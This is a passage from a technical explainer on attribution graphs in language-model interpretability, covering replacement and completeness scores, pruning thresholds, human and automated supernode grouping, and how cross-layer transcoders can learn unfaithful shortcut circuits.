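$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{o,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}$$

$E$ is the set of prompt tokens, and $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes. The completeness sums cover only nodes with inputs, which are the features and the output. The output has a weight of 1.

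The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through an unbroken chain of features. In the toy graph, the token reaches the output through F1 with a strength of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and through F2 alone with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the replacement score is 0.57. The error nodes account for the other 0.43, of which 0.20 goes straight to the output, 0.18 enters at F2 and 0.05 enters at F1.

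The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs and averages them, with more weight for influential nodes. The error-free shares are 0.8 for the output, 0.7 for F2 and 0.9 for F1, and the weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.5:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.6 + 0.5} = \frac{1.67}{2.1} \approx 0.80$$

The completeness score depends on which nodes a program includes in these sums. Token and error nodes have no inputs, so one could argue that none of their input comes from error and give each a share of 1. Including them this way would raise the toy graph's score to 0.86. Researchers who compare completeness scores from different software should first check that the programs sum over the same nodes.

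The completeness score is usually higher than the replacement score because it doesn't count error at one step again at the next. The replacement score falls with every step in a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from error nodes, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are, but a two-step path keeps 64% of its strength and a four-step path keeps 41%.

This probably explains most of the difference between two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph scored 0.80 on completeness and the PLT graph 0.78, so they cover individual steps about equally well. But the CLT graph scored 0.61 on replacement and the PLT graph only 0.37. The replacement score is therefore more relevant to a claim about the whole route from the prompt to the answer. For a claim about one step,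 the most useful figure is the share of error in that step's own input.

Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features. A feature with a wrong label or no discernible meaning counts as much as one that passed every test in the previous section. In the toy graph, replacing F1 with an unintelligible feature with the same edges would leave both scores unchanged.

Pruning also lowers both scores if the software counts the removed nodes as error. Lindsey and colleagues count them this way, adding each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. Researchers should therefore state whether a reported score applies to the full graph or the pruned one.

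### Published scores

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) presents an open library that trains CLTs and uses circuit-tracer to compute graphs. The paper reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but doesn't name the prompts. Its example graph, for GPT-2 with the text 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

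In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported lower scores for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared four CLTs that select active features in different ways. Their new design, which scored best, sets a fixed total of active features per token for all layers combined, while an older design gives every layer the same number.

| Source | Model | Transcoders | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
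|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer test model | CLT | One ("telephone") | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer test model | PLTs | The same one | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | Not named | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Four CLTs | 100, without easy ones | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.89 to 0.90 |

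The table doesn't show that the CLTs for GPT-2 are better than those for Qwen, because the prompts and models differ. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the right next token with less than about 82% confidence, and the token was fairly rare and did not appear earlier in the prompt. These rules remove predictions that need little computation, such as repeating a name. A set of short, familiar phrases would probably score higher with the same CLT.

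Even on the same prompts, a higher score can come from using more features. The CLT with the second-best replacement score (0.589) had the worst reconstruction of the MLP outputs, leaving 32% of their variation unexplained, compared with 27% for the best. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best one, because more features give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. But a graph with more features is harder to read. A comparison of scores should therefore include the number of active features.

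The best CLT's replacement score of 0.617 means that 38% of the influence on the answer still started at error nodes. No published threshold separates acceptable graphs from poor ones, and choosing one would be hard because the effect of error depends on where it enters the graph. In a Dallas graph, the path from "Dallas" to "Texas" may still be well supported if most of the error goes straight to the output. But if most of it enters at the "Texas" feature, the graph can't show what activated that feature, which is the central step of the claim.

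### Why an exact match says little about fidelity

The error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model produces the same output as the original, however good or bad the transcoders are, so this match is not strong evidence for the graph. If the transcoders always output zero, the graph would have no features, but the outputs would still match exactly because the error nodes would contain the complete MLP outputs.

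For the same reason, a match can't show which of two graphs is right. The CLT and PLT graphs for the "telephone" prompt both reproduce the output exactly but describe different routes to it.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. For example, the line $6x - 9$ and the function $x^2$ both equal 9 at $x = 3$, but at $x = 5$ the line gives 21 and the function gives 25. If anything, the comparison overstates the local replacement model's accuracy, because the line also has the same slope as the function at $x = 3$ and so is nearly right for small changes. Error nodes correct only the value, so the local replacement model's response to even a tiny change depends on the transcoders.

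A circuit claim is about how the model would respond if its features were changed. It implies, for instance, that the model would be less likely to answer "Austin" if the "Texas" features were weaker. To test this, researchers have to change the features in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

### What 50% agreement without error nodes means

A harder test is to run the replacement model without error nodes and without freezing anything. In this test, Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, matched the original model on half of the prompts. All of the tested prompts were ones the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

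The model chooses from a whole vocabulary of tokens, so agreement on half of these prompts is far above chance, and the CLT must have captured a good deal of what the MLPs do. Agreement is also a strict test because errors accumulate. The reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5% across layers, but an error in one layer changes the input to the next layer's features. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, and its features become less reliable as the run's activations move further from those.

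A replacement model may miss the right word by a small margin even though its features describe most of the computation. It may also reach the right word through a different computation from the original model's. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all graphs are wrong. It also applies to only one CLT and one model, so anyone who wants a figure for Gemma-2-2B with PLTs would have to run the same test on that setup.

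When a replacement model run without error nodes agrees more closely with the original model, its graphs don't always improve. Lindsey and colleagues continued training a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Similarly, transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output reproduced GPT-2's MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary PLTs, but their graphs generally didn't score higher. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the extra connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

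Draye and colleagues tried training transcoders directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Researchers therefore still train most transcoders for low reconstruction error and check the graph scores afterwards.

### Where to make the graph

A user can make graphs on Neuronpedia, in a Google Colab notebook, or on their own machine. The table combines information from the circuit-tracer paper and the documentation for version 0.5.0, both by Hanna and colleagues.

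| | Neuronpedia | Google Colab | Local installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B | Any supported model with transcoders |
| Hardware the user needs | None | None (free graphics processor with 15 GB of memory) | At least 15 GB of graphics memory for Gemma-2-2B, up to 40 GB for larger models |
| Programming | None | A prepared notebook | Python or the command line |
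| Automatic labels | Yes | No | No |
| Interventions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to start. Its main limits are the choice of models and the length of the prompt. In August 2025 it allowed 64 tokens, which is plenty for the Dallas prompt but too few for most conversations or documents.

Colab suits people who want to change the code but have no GPU. Its free machines have 12.7 GB of RAM, so Hanna and colleagues offer only Gemma-2-2B there. To run the model within that limit, the library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them, since the transcoders are often much larger than the model.

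A local installation provides all the library's functions and the largest choice of models. The paper describes graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The newer documentation also lists transcoders for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced support for transcoders from Meta that keep a fixed number of features active.

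The larger models are harder to run. The Gemma 3 models require the library's second backend, which the documentation describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. According to the paper, the model also has to fit on one graphics processor. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model alone take up 54 GB, which is more than the 40 GB the paper recommends for larger models.

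If no transcoders exist for a model, the user has to train them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, training a CLT with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours.

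## Turning a graph into a circuit diagram

The circuit diagrams in papers usually consist of a few labelled boxes joined by arrows, while the attribution graph behind them can have millions of edges. To make the diagram, an analyst first prunes the graph with software and then makes most of the remaining choices by hand. The analyst reads the features that are left, pins those that seem important, and sorts them into labelled groups. Annotating one graph fully can take one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu's *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

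### Pruning

The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues removes nodes, then edges. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps them in order, stopping when the next node would take their combined influence past a chosen share of the total, called the node threshold. A higher threshold keeps more nodes.

The table shows how this works with ten invented influences that add up to 2.00. (The sum can exceed 1 because a path counts once for every node along it.)

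| Node | Influence | Running total | Kept at 0.6 | Kept at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" feature | 0.48 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Token "Dallas" | 0.36 | 42% | Yes | Yes |
| Token "capital" | 0.30 | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| First "Texas" feature | 0.20 | 67% | No | Yes |
| Error node at "is" | 0.18 | 76% | No | Yes |
| "Capital cities" feature | 0.16 | 84% | No | No |
| Second "Texas" feature | 0.14 | 91% | No | No |
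| "State" feature | 0.10 | 96% | No | No |
| "Southern states" feature | 0.05 | 98.5% | No | No |
| Punctuation feature | 0.03 | 100% | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.6, no Texas features remain, and an analyst might conclude that the model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". At 0.8, one Texas feature appears, which makes the two-step explanation through Texas possible.

The result also depends on how the transcoder divides concepts into features. The two Texas features have a combined influence of 0.34. A single Texas feature with that influence would rank third and survive even at 0.6, and the token "capital" would drop out instead. Pruning therefore tends to remove concepts that a transcoder spreads over many features.

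The second step scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. For example, an edge that supplies half the input of a node with influence 0.20 scores 0.10. The software keeps the highest-scoring edges until they reach the edge threshold. With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

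Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary". They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. Other researchers use different thresholds, sometimes within one paper. In the circuit-tracer paper, Hanna and colleagues use a node threshold of 0.8 in their code example, but 0.6 in the link to their Dallas graph and 0.7 in the link to a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan.

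These settings also apply at different stages: the code prunes the graph before saving it, while the link sets a filter in the viewer. The filter can hide more nodes but can't restore those already pruned. Someone who opens the Dallas link therefore starts with a sparser view than someone who follows the code example, and may not know that moving the filter could reveal more.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the size of a graph. For Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues got 40 to 80 nodes per graph at a threshold of 0.4 and about 585 features at 0.7, though on different prompts. At 0.4, one of their 100 graphs for questions about capitals had no feature for the state or country in question.

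### Clicking, pinning and labelling

Analysts often start at the predicted word and work backwards. They click through the strongest inputs of each node, read the dashboards and pin the nodes worth keeping.

Pinning is in effect a second round of pruning, done without a formula. Patel and colleagues studied 15 hand-annotated example graphs, in which annotators had grouped an average of 34 features per graph. No score shows why they left out the rest. An analyst who expects to find Texas is more likely to open the nodes with Texan labels. An analyst who follows only the strongest input at each step can miss a path made of many weak edges.

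Features in early and late layers are the easiest to label. According to Ameisen and colleagues, early features often respond to particular words, and late features often promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the analyst may also look at what they connect to in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

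An analyst can use a feature's connections to settle an ambiguous label. But if they call a feature "Texas" because it gets input from "Dallas" and feeds "Austin", the label is no longer independent evidence that the path goes through Texas. It helps to label the feature from its dashboard before looking at its connections, and to note any later change.

### Grouping into supernodes

A graph often has several features that do the same job on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and the three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treated them as one supernode.

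The grouping is specific to the prompt. In a text about the word "digital", the same three features might belong in separate groups. A supernode can also include features that mainly respond to something else. The "Michael Jordan" group in another of their graphs has a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player. A supernode's label therefore describes at most what its features have in common on one prompt, and doesn't establish what each feature represents in general.

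Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They describe grouping as "inherently somewhat subjective".

The arrows in the final diagram also depend on the groups. For an arrow from group $S$ to group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average:

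$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

Here $A'_{t,s}$ is the normalised edge from node $s$ to node $t$, and $x_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose a "Texas" group has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, half of it from the token "Dallas". The second gets 75% of its input from the first feature, 10% from "Dallas" and the rest from elsewhere. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" then has a strength of

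$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.42$$

If the analyst moves the second feature into its own group, the value on this arrow rises to 0.5, and a new arrow with a value of 0.75 appears between the two groups. The model and the graph are unchanged, but the diagram has an extra step.

### The published Dallas diagram

Hanna and colleagues link to an annotated Neuronpedia graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. The web address lists the pinned nodes and their groups, so anyone can check what the diagram contains. The diagram has 26 pinned nodes, 22 of which are features. The analyst put 19 of these features into five groups.

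| Group or node type | Nodes | Layers | Active at |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 | "capital" |
| "state" | 2 | 0, 6 | "state" |
| "Texas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 | "Dallas" |
| "preposition followed by place name" | 2 | 18, 19 | "is" |
| "capital cities / say a capital city" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 | "is" |
| Ungrouped features | 3 | 18, 20, 23 | "is" |
| Prompt tokens | 3 | – | "capital", "state", "Dallas" |
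| Output token | 1 | – | "Austin" |

The diagram fits the usual two-step explanation, but another analyst could have drawn it differently at several points.

All six pinned features at the word "Dallas", including one from layer 4, are in the "Texas" group, and there is no "Dallas" group. If the layer 4 feature responds to the city rather than the state, the step from Dallas to Texas happens inside the "Texas" group, where the diagram can't show it. An analyst who wanted to demonstrate that step would put the features for the city and those for the state in separate groups.

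Feature 15589 of layer 20 appears twice. At "Dallas" it belongs to the "Texas" group, and at "is" it stands alone. Keeping the two separate lets readers see information about Texas arriving at the position where the model makes its prediction. Putting both in the "Texas" group would simplify the diagram but hide that transfer.

The label "preposition followed by place name" is odd because both features in the group are active at the verb "is". The label presumably describes their top examples. "Say a place name" would suit this prompt better, but it is a stronger claim because it describes the features' effect on the output.

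The label "capital cities / say a capital city" makes two claims about the features in the group: that they stand for capital cities, and that they promote capital cities as output. The automatic label of one member, the "cities" feature (21:5943), has the same ambiguity. Patel and colleagues had a language model group features and told it not to mix those that stand for a concept with those that promote it. An analyst following the same rule would have to split this group.

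The most important choice is whether to show the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that, on a similar prompt, Gemma-2-2B uses both the Texas step and shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. The published link pins the token "Dallas" and the output "Austin", so the viewer can draw a direct edge between them. But a shortcut can also run through a feature that is active at "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" without involving Texas, and the diagram will omit this route if the analyst doesn't pin that feature. Showing the shortcut as a second path would support the claim that the model relies partly on Texas, while leaving it out to keep the figure simple would suggest that the model relies on Texas alone.

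The link also differs from the paper's description. Hanna and colleagues write that they used their cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 per layer. But the highest number among the link's 22 features is 15,589. It is extremely unlikely that 22 features from that transcoder would all have numbers this low, so the linked graph almost certainly uses the smaller per-layer transcoders.

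### How programs form the groups

Three recent methods automate the grouping, and each uses different evidence to decide which features belong together. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use each feature's responses to new prompts. (They introduced the method in November 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026, which is where the figures below come from.) For the Dallas prompt, a language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five short texts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records where each feature is most active in these texts, and fixed rules then assign it one of four roles:

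- A feature that always peaks on the same content word is a detector for that word.
- A feature that peaks on several related content words stands for a broader concept.
- A feature with activity spread over much of the text represents a relationship.
- A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on words like "is" or "the" is a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. One CLT feature from layer 20 shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas prompt it is active only at "is", so it could be a feature for that word. On the extra prompts it is most active on "the" just before "capital city", and the software names it "Say (capital)". This name is debatable, because the feature is also fairly active on the "is" before "Austin", which would also fit "say a capital city".

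The rules are explicit, so a researcher can trace and change any assignment. Changing one threshold by 10% moved no more than 1.5% of features to a different role. But the choice of four roles is partly for convenience, because clustering algorithms found 8 to 13 groups in the same measurements. The names can also vary between prompts. When the same feature appeared in the graphs for two US states, the software put it in the same supernode 77% of the time and in unrelated ones 7%. For prompts about books, the figures were 48% and 40%, perhaps partly because the software has trouble matching literary names.

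Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, published in April, group MLP neurons by what they do in the graph. For each neuron, the software calculates how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word. It then compares neurons on both measures. If $a$ is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and $c$ the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

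$$\frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Two neurons with very similar inputs ($a = 0.9$) but different effects ($c = 0.1$) score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The low score keeps neurons that promote a word apart from neurons that suppress it. When the researchers divided the neurons into 64 groups, almost no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs for a standard clustering method. They had to choose the number of groups by hand, and used 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice.

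The simplest method is the one Patel and colleagues published in August. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes and suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. But the model isn't given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. A human analyst uses all three, and without the edges the groups can't reflect how information flows through the graph.

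### How the groups compare with human ones

Birardi and Paulo compared their Dallas groups with the human-made groups from the published link by using each set to change the model's answer. For questions about cities in the 49 other states, they suppressed the groups for the original state and added features from the Dallas groups. The model answered "Austin" for 40 states with their groups and 38 with the human-made ones.

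A control experiment is more informative than this near-tie. Shuffling the group labels among the human analyst's 22 features produced "Austin" for none of the 49 states. The grouping therefore carried information that the choice of features alone did not. Ungrouped sets of the most influential features succeeded for at most six states.

The human analyst's groups worked almost as well as the automatic ones with far fewer features. The automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, and each attempt added about 97 of them on average, compared with 4 for the human groups. However, the comparison covers only one annotated graph, and it may involve two kinds of feature, since Birardi and Paulo used a CLT and the graph at the published link apparently doesn't.

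Arora and colleagues compared an expert's labels with a language model's for eight groups that researchers had already made by hand for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both labeled each group from the same examples. A second language model then used the labels to predict the groups' inputs and effects. For inputs, predictions from the two sets of labels correlated about equally well with the true values (0.78 for the expert's and 0.77 for the language model's). For effects, the language model's labels did better, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65.

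The comparison slightly favoured the language model, because the researchers used the same score to pick the best of its 20 attempts. The result also doesn't show that the method would have found these eight groups, because both participants were given them.

The method sometimes mislabelled a group's role even when scores were high. In the medical study, it labelled one group "urgent medication reminders". When the researchers switched that group off, the model stopped giving harmful advice. They concluded that the group probably relates to following instructions in general.

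Patel and colleagues used the 15 hand-annotated example graphs that come with circuit-tracer. The prompts include simple sums, analogies about currencies, and prompts in three languages about the sport Michael Jordan plays, but not the Dallas question. A language model wrote a description of each group from the descriptions of its features. In one test, a language model used the group's description to pick the group's feature from ten candidates. In the other, a language model used the description to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

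| Groups | Correct feature (chance: 10%) | Correct texts (chance: 50%) | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups seem clearly better on the first test, but that test favors them in two ways. It consists of matching written feature descriptions, and the language model formed its groups from such descriptions, while the human annotators could also use the graph. The wrong candidates also came from features that nobody had grouped. A person who pins three good Texas features and ignores a fourth leaves the fourth as a misleading candidate, while a program that groups every Texas feature doesn't. The second test uses actual texts, so it is less affected by the reliance on descriptions, and the human and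 automatic groups did about equally well on it.

Neither test measures whether the program and the annotators grouped the same features together. Patel and colleagues' side-by-side examples show that they sometimes didn't. For a French question about the season after spring, the human annotators had a general group for seasons and times of year, while the program had a separate "say summer" group. Both diagrams are reasonable, but only the program's shows the answer as a distinct step.

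A more serious problem appeared when Patel and colleagues tried about 200 addition prompts. Earlier work had found that language models add with two parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. The program made 1,885 groups, and a language-model judge found that only 12 of their names referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second. Groups score well on these tests when their members belong together, even if they reveal nothing about how the model adds.

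On questions about capitals, the program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 graphs, and suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely. Finding the groups so often is good evidence that such features are usually present. It is weaker evidence that the program could discover an unexpected step, because GPT-5 mini could already link Dallas to Texas. It was also given the prompt and the most likely answers, with instructions to prefer specific place names and keep intermediate reasoning steps.

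Patel and colleagues also tried a search without a known answer. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had a stronger language model rate them. They then read ten of the graphs and considered two interesting. In one, river features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. Not having to read the other 990 graphs is useful even if many of the groups are imperfect, as long as someone tests the findings afterwards.

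### Agreement between annotators

Agreement with a human annotator shows that a program can save time and produce a similar diagram. It doesn't show that either diagram is correct, because people and language models read the same dashboards and may expect the same intermediate steps. The groups for the Dallas question vary even so:

| Source | Model and units | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Link from Hanna and colleagues (human) | Gemma-2-2B, transcoder features | Capital, state, Texas, preposition before a place name, capital cities |
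| Birardi and Paulo (automatic) | Gemma-2-2B, CLT features | Capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, say "capital", say "Texas", say "Austin" |
| Groups in *ADAG* (human) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | Capital, state, Texas, Dallas, location, say Austin, say a capital, say a location |
| Groups in *ADAG* (automatic) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 64 groups, including "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token" |

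Some of the variation comes from the different models and units. But the last two rows use the same model and the same kind of unit, and the human version still has separate groups for Dallas and Texas, while the automatic one combines them. The separation matters because the circuit claim is that the model gets from Dallas to Texas.

None of the three papers reports that two people annotated the same graph independently. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how closely a program should match a human annotator. If two experts put only 60% of the features in corresponding groups, a program that matches one expert on 60% of the features is doing as well as the other expert.

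Two analysts could compare their groupings of the same pruned graph using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for chance agreement. Birardi and Paulo already use it to compare their four roles with the results of clustering algorithms. The index would measure agreement only on the grouping, so the analysts should also compare which nodes they pinned and whether they drew the direct path from Dallas to Austin.

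## Where the graph can misdescribe the model

A graph can show a computation that the model doesn't perform, even when the graph's scores are good, its labels are accurate and every analyst agrees on its groups. Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP outputs with few active features, not for matching the model's steps. Different computations can produce the same output, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

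A transcoder stands in for a step of the model's computation, and it can match that step's output on ordinary text while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that the field underrated this risk when it moved to transcoders from SAEs, which only have to describe what the activations contain.

### Skipped steps

The clearest demonstration concerns CLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first of the network's two layers has four neurons:

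$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The true circuit is therefore known. It runs from the inputs to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and from there to $i$.

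The researchers trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both learned to reproduce the two layers perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does. The CLT used no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer at once. Four more detect that one of the XORs is false. The CLT had learned a lookup table, and a graph made with it would show the inputs leading to $i$ in a single step. Both graphs would get perfect replacement and completeness scores, because neither transcoder leaves any error.

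Training favours the table because extra decoders cost almost nothing. Some CLTs simply limit the number of active features, so a feature that is already active can write to more layers for free. Others penalise the length of a feature's decoder, but they measure its decoders for all layers as one long vector. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of $N$ layers, that length is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

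while $N$ separate features would cost $N$. For 16 layers, the costs are 4 and 16.

A lookup table grows quickly with the size of the problem. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would have to cover the 1,024 input combinations that make the expression true. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be impossible for much of what a language model does, and they expect CLTs to skip only some steps.

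They found signs of this in two language models. For GPT-2 Small, they trained both kinds of transcoder on 100 million tokens, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from GPT-2's activations. For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing transcoders and several dozen prompts, and added up the positive edge weights layer by layer. The total grew steadily with depth for the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

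A CLT is meant to produce some of this shift, since one early feature can represent a concept that the model keeps strengthening in later layers. But the layer totals can't show whether a feature rightly persists from layer 0 to layer 10 or is a shortcut that bypasses layers 1 to 9.

A more specific case comes from Gemma-2-2B, which predicts "sell" with near certainty in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features are active at the word "or". One promotes any form of "sell". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. On this evidence, the model relies heavily on general grammar, and its memory of the licence adds a correction. The CLT graph also has a "sell" feature and one for the commas in this particular list, but these get their input mainly from features in layers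 0 and 1 that represent single tokens or are always active. On that evidence, the model recites the licence from memory.

The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new texts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph. This is good evidence that the CLT graph leaves out something in the model, though the features missed nine of the 20 lists. The researchers concede that without a known circuit to compare against, the extra structure could be an artifact of the PLTs.

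Graph scores can't settle such a disagreement. On 260 prompts for GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of parameters. But each step on a path adds error, so a CLT can also score higher by skipping steps.

Comparing outputs doesn't help much either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model behaved almost identically whether CLTs or PLTs replaced its MLP layers. The paper then uses CLTs because only they make one layer's contribution to a later one explicit, but that contribution is the information in doubt here. A blog post on models with few non-zero weights, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, similarly warns that optimising only for small circuits and good task performance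 may produce misleading explanations.

Readers of an early version of the CLT study disagreed about how much it matters if a circuit is unfaithful. One argued that it's a problem only if the circuit leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as a program can multiply by repeated addition or by the method children learn in school.

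Changing a value inside the toy network tests the CLT's circuit without new inputs. Take $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If someone sets $e$ to 0 between the two layers, the network computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1) = 0$. According to the CLT's circuit, $i$ should stay at 1, because no path leads from $e$ to $i$. The CLT is therefore wrong about this change, even though it is right about all 16 inputs. The objection is fair if the goal is only to predict outputs. But a claim about the circuit also covers changes like this one, so the objection is too lenient for someone who claims that the model goes through Texas.

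The researchers suggest several remedies, which they had not yet tested systematically. The one they consider most promising is to add up decoder lengths layer by layer, so that $N$ decoders incur a penalty of $N$. They also propose letting each feature write only to the next few layers, penalising large differences between layers in the number of active features, and rewarding features that follow the activity of the model's own neurons. A reader who tried summing decoder lengths this way on Qwen3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

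### Memorised examples

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can't skip a layer, because it reads the residual stream just before an MLP and has to reproduce that MLP's output. This limits how far its computation can differ from the model's, but it can still produce the right output through a different computation from the one the MLP uses.

Olah shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry of a vector, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random vectors learned almost exactly these two features for each entry. Olah then made one vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and outputs it:

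$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The layer processes $p$ like any other vector, but the extra feature lets the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three. How strongly such features formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the pressure for sparsity.

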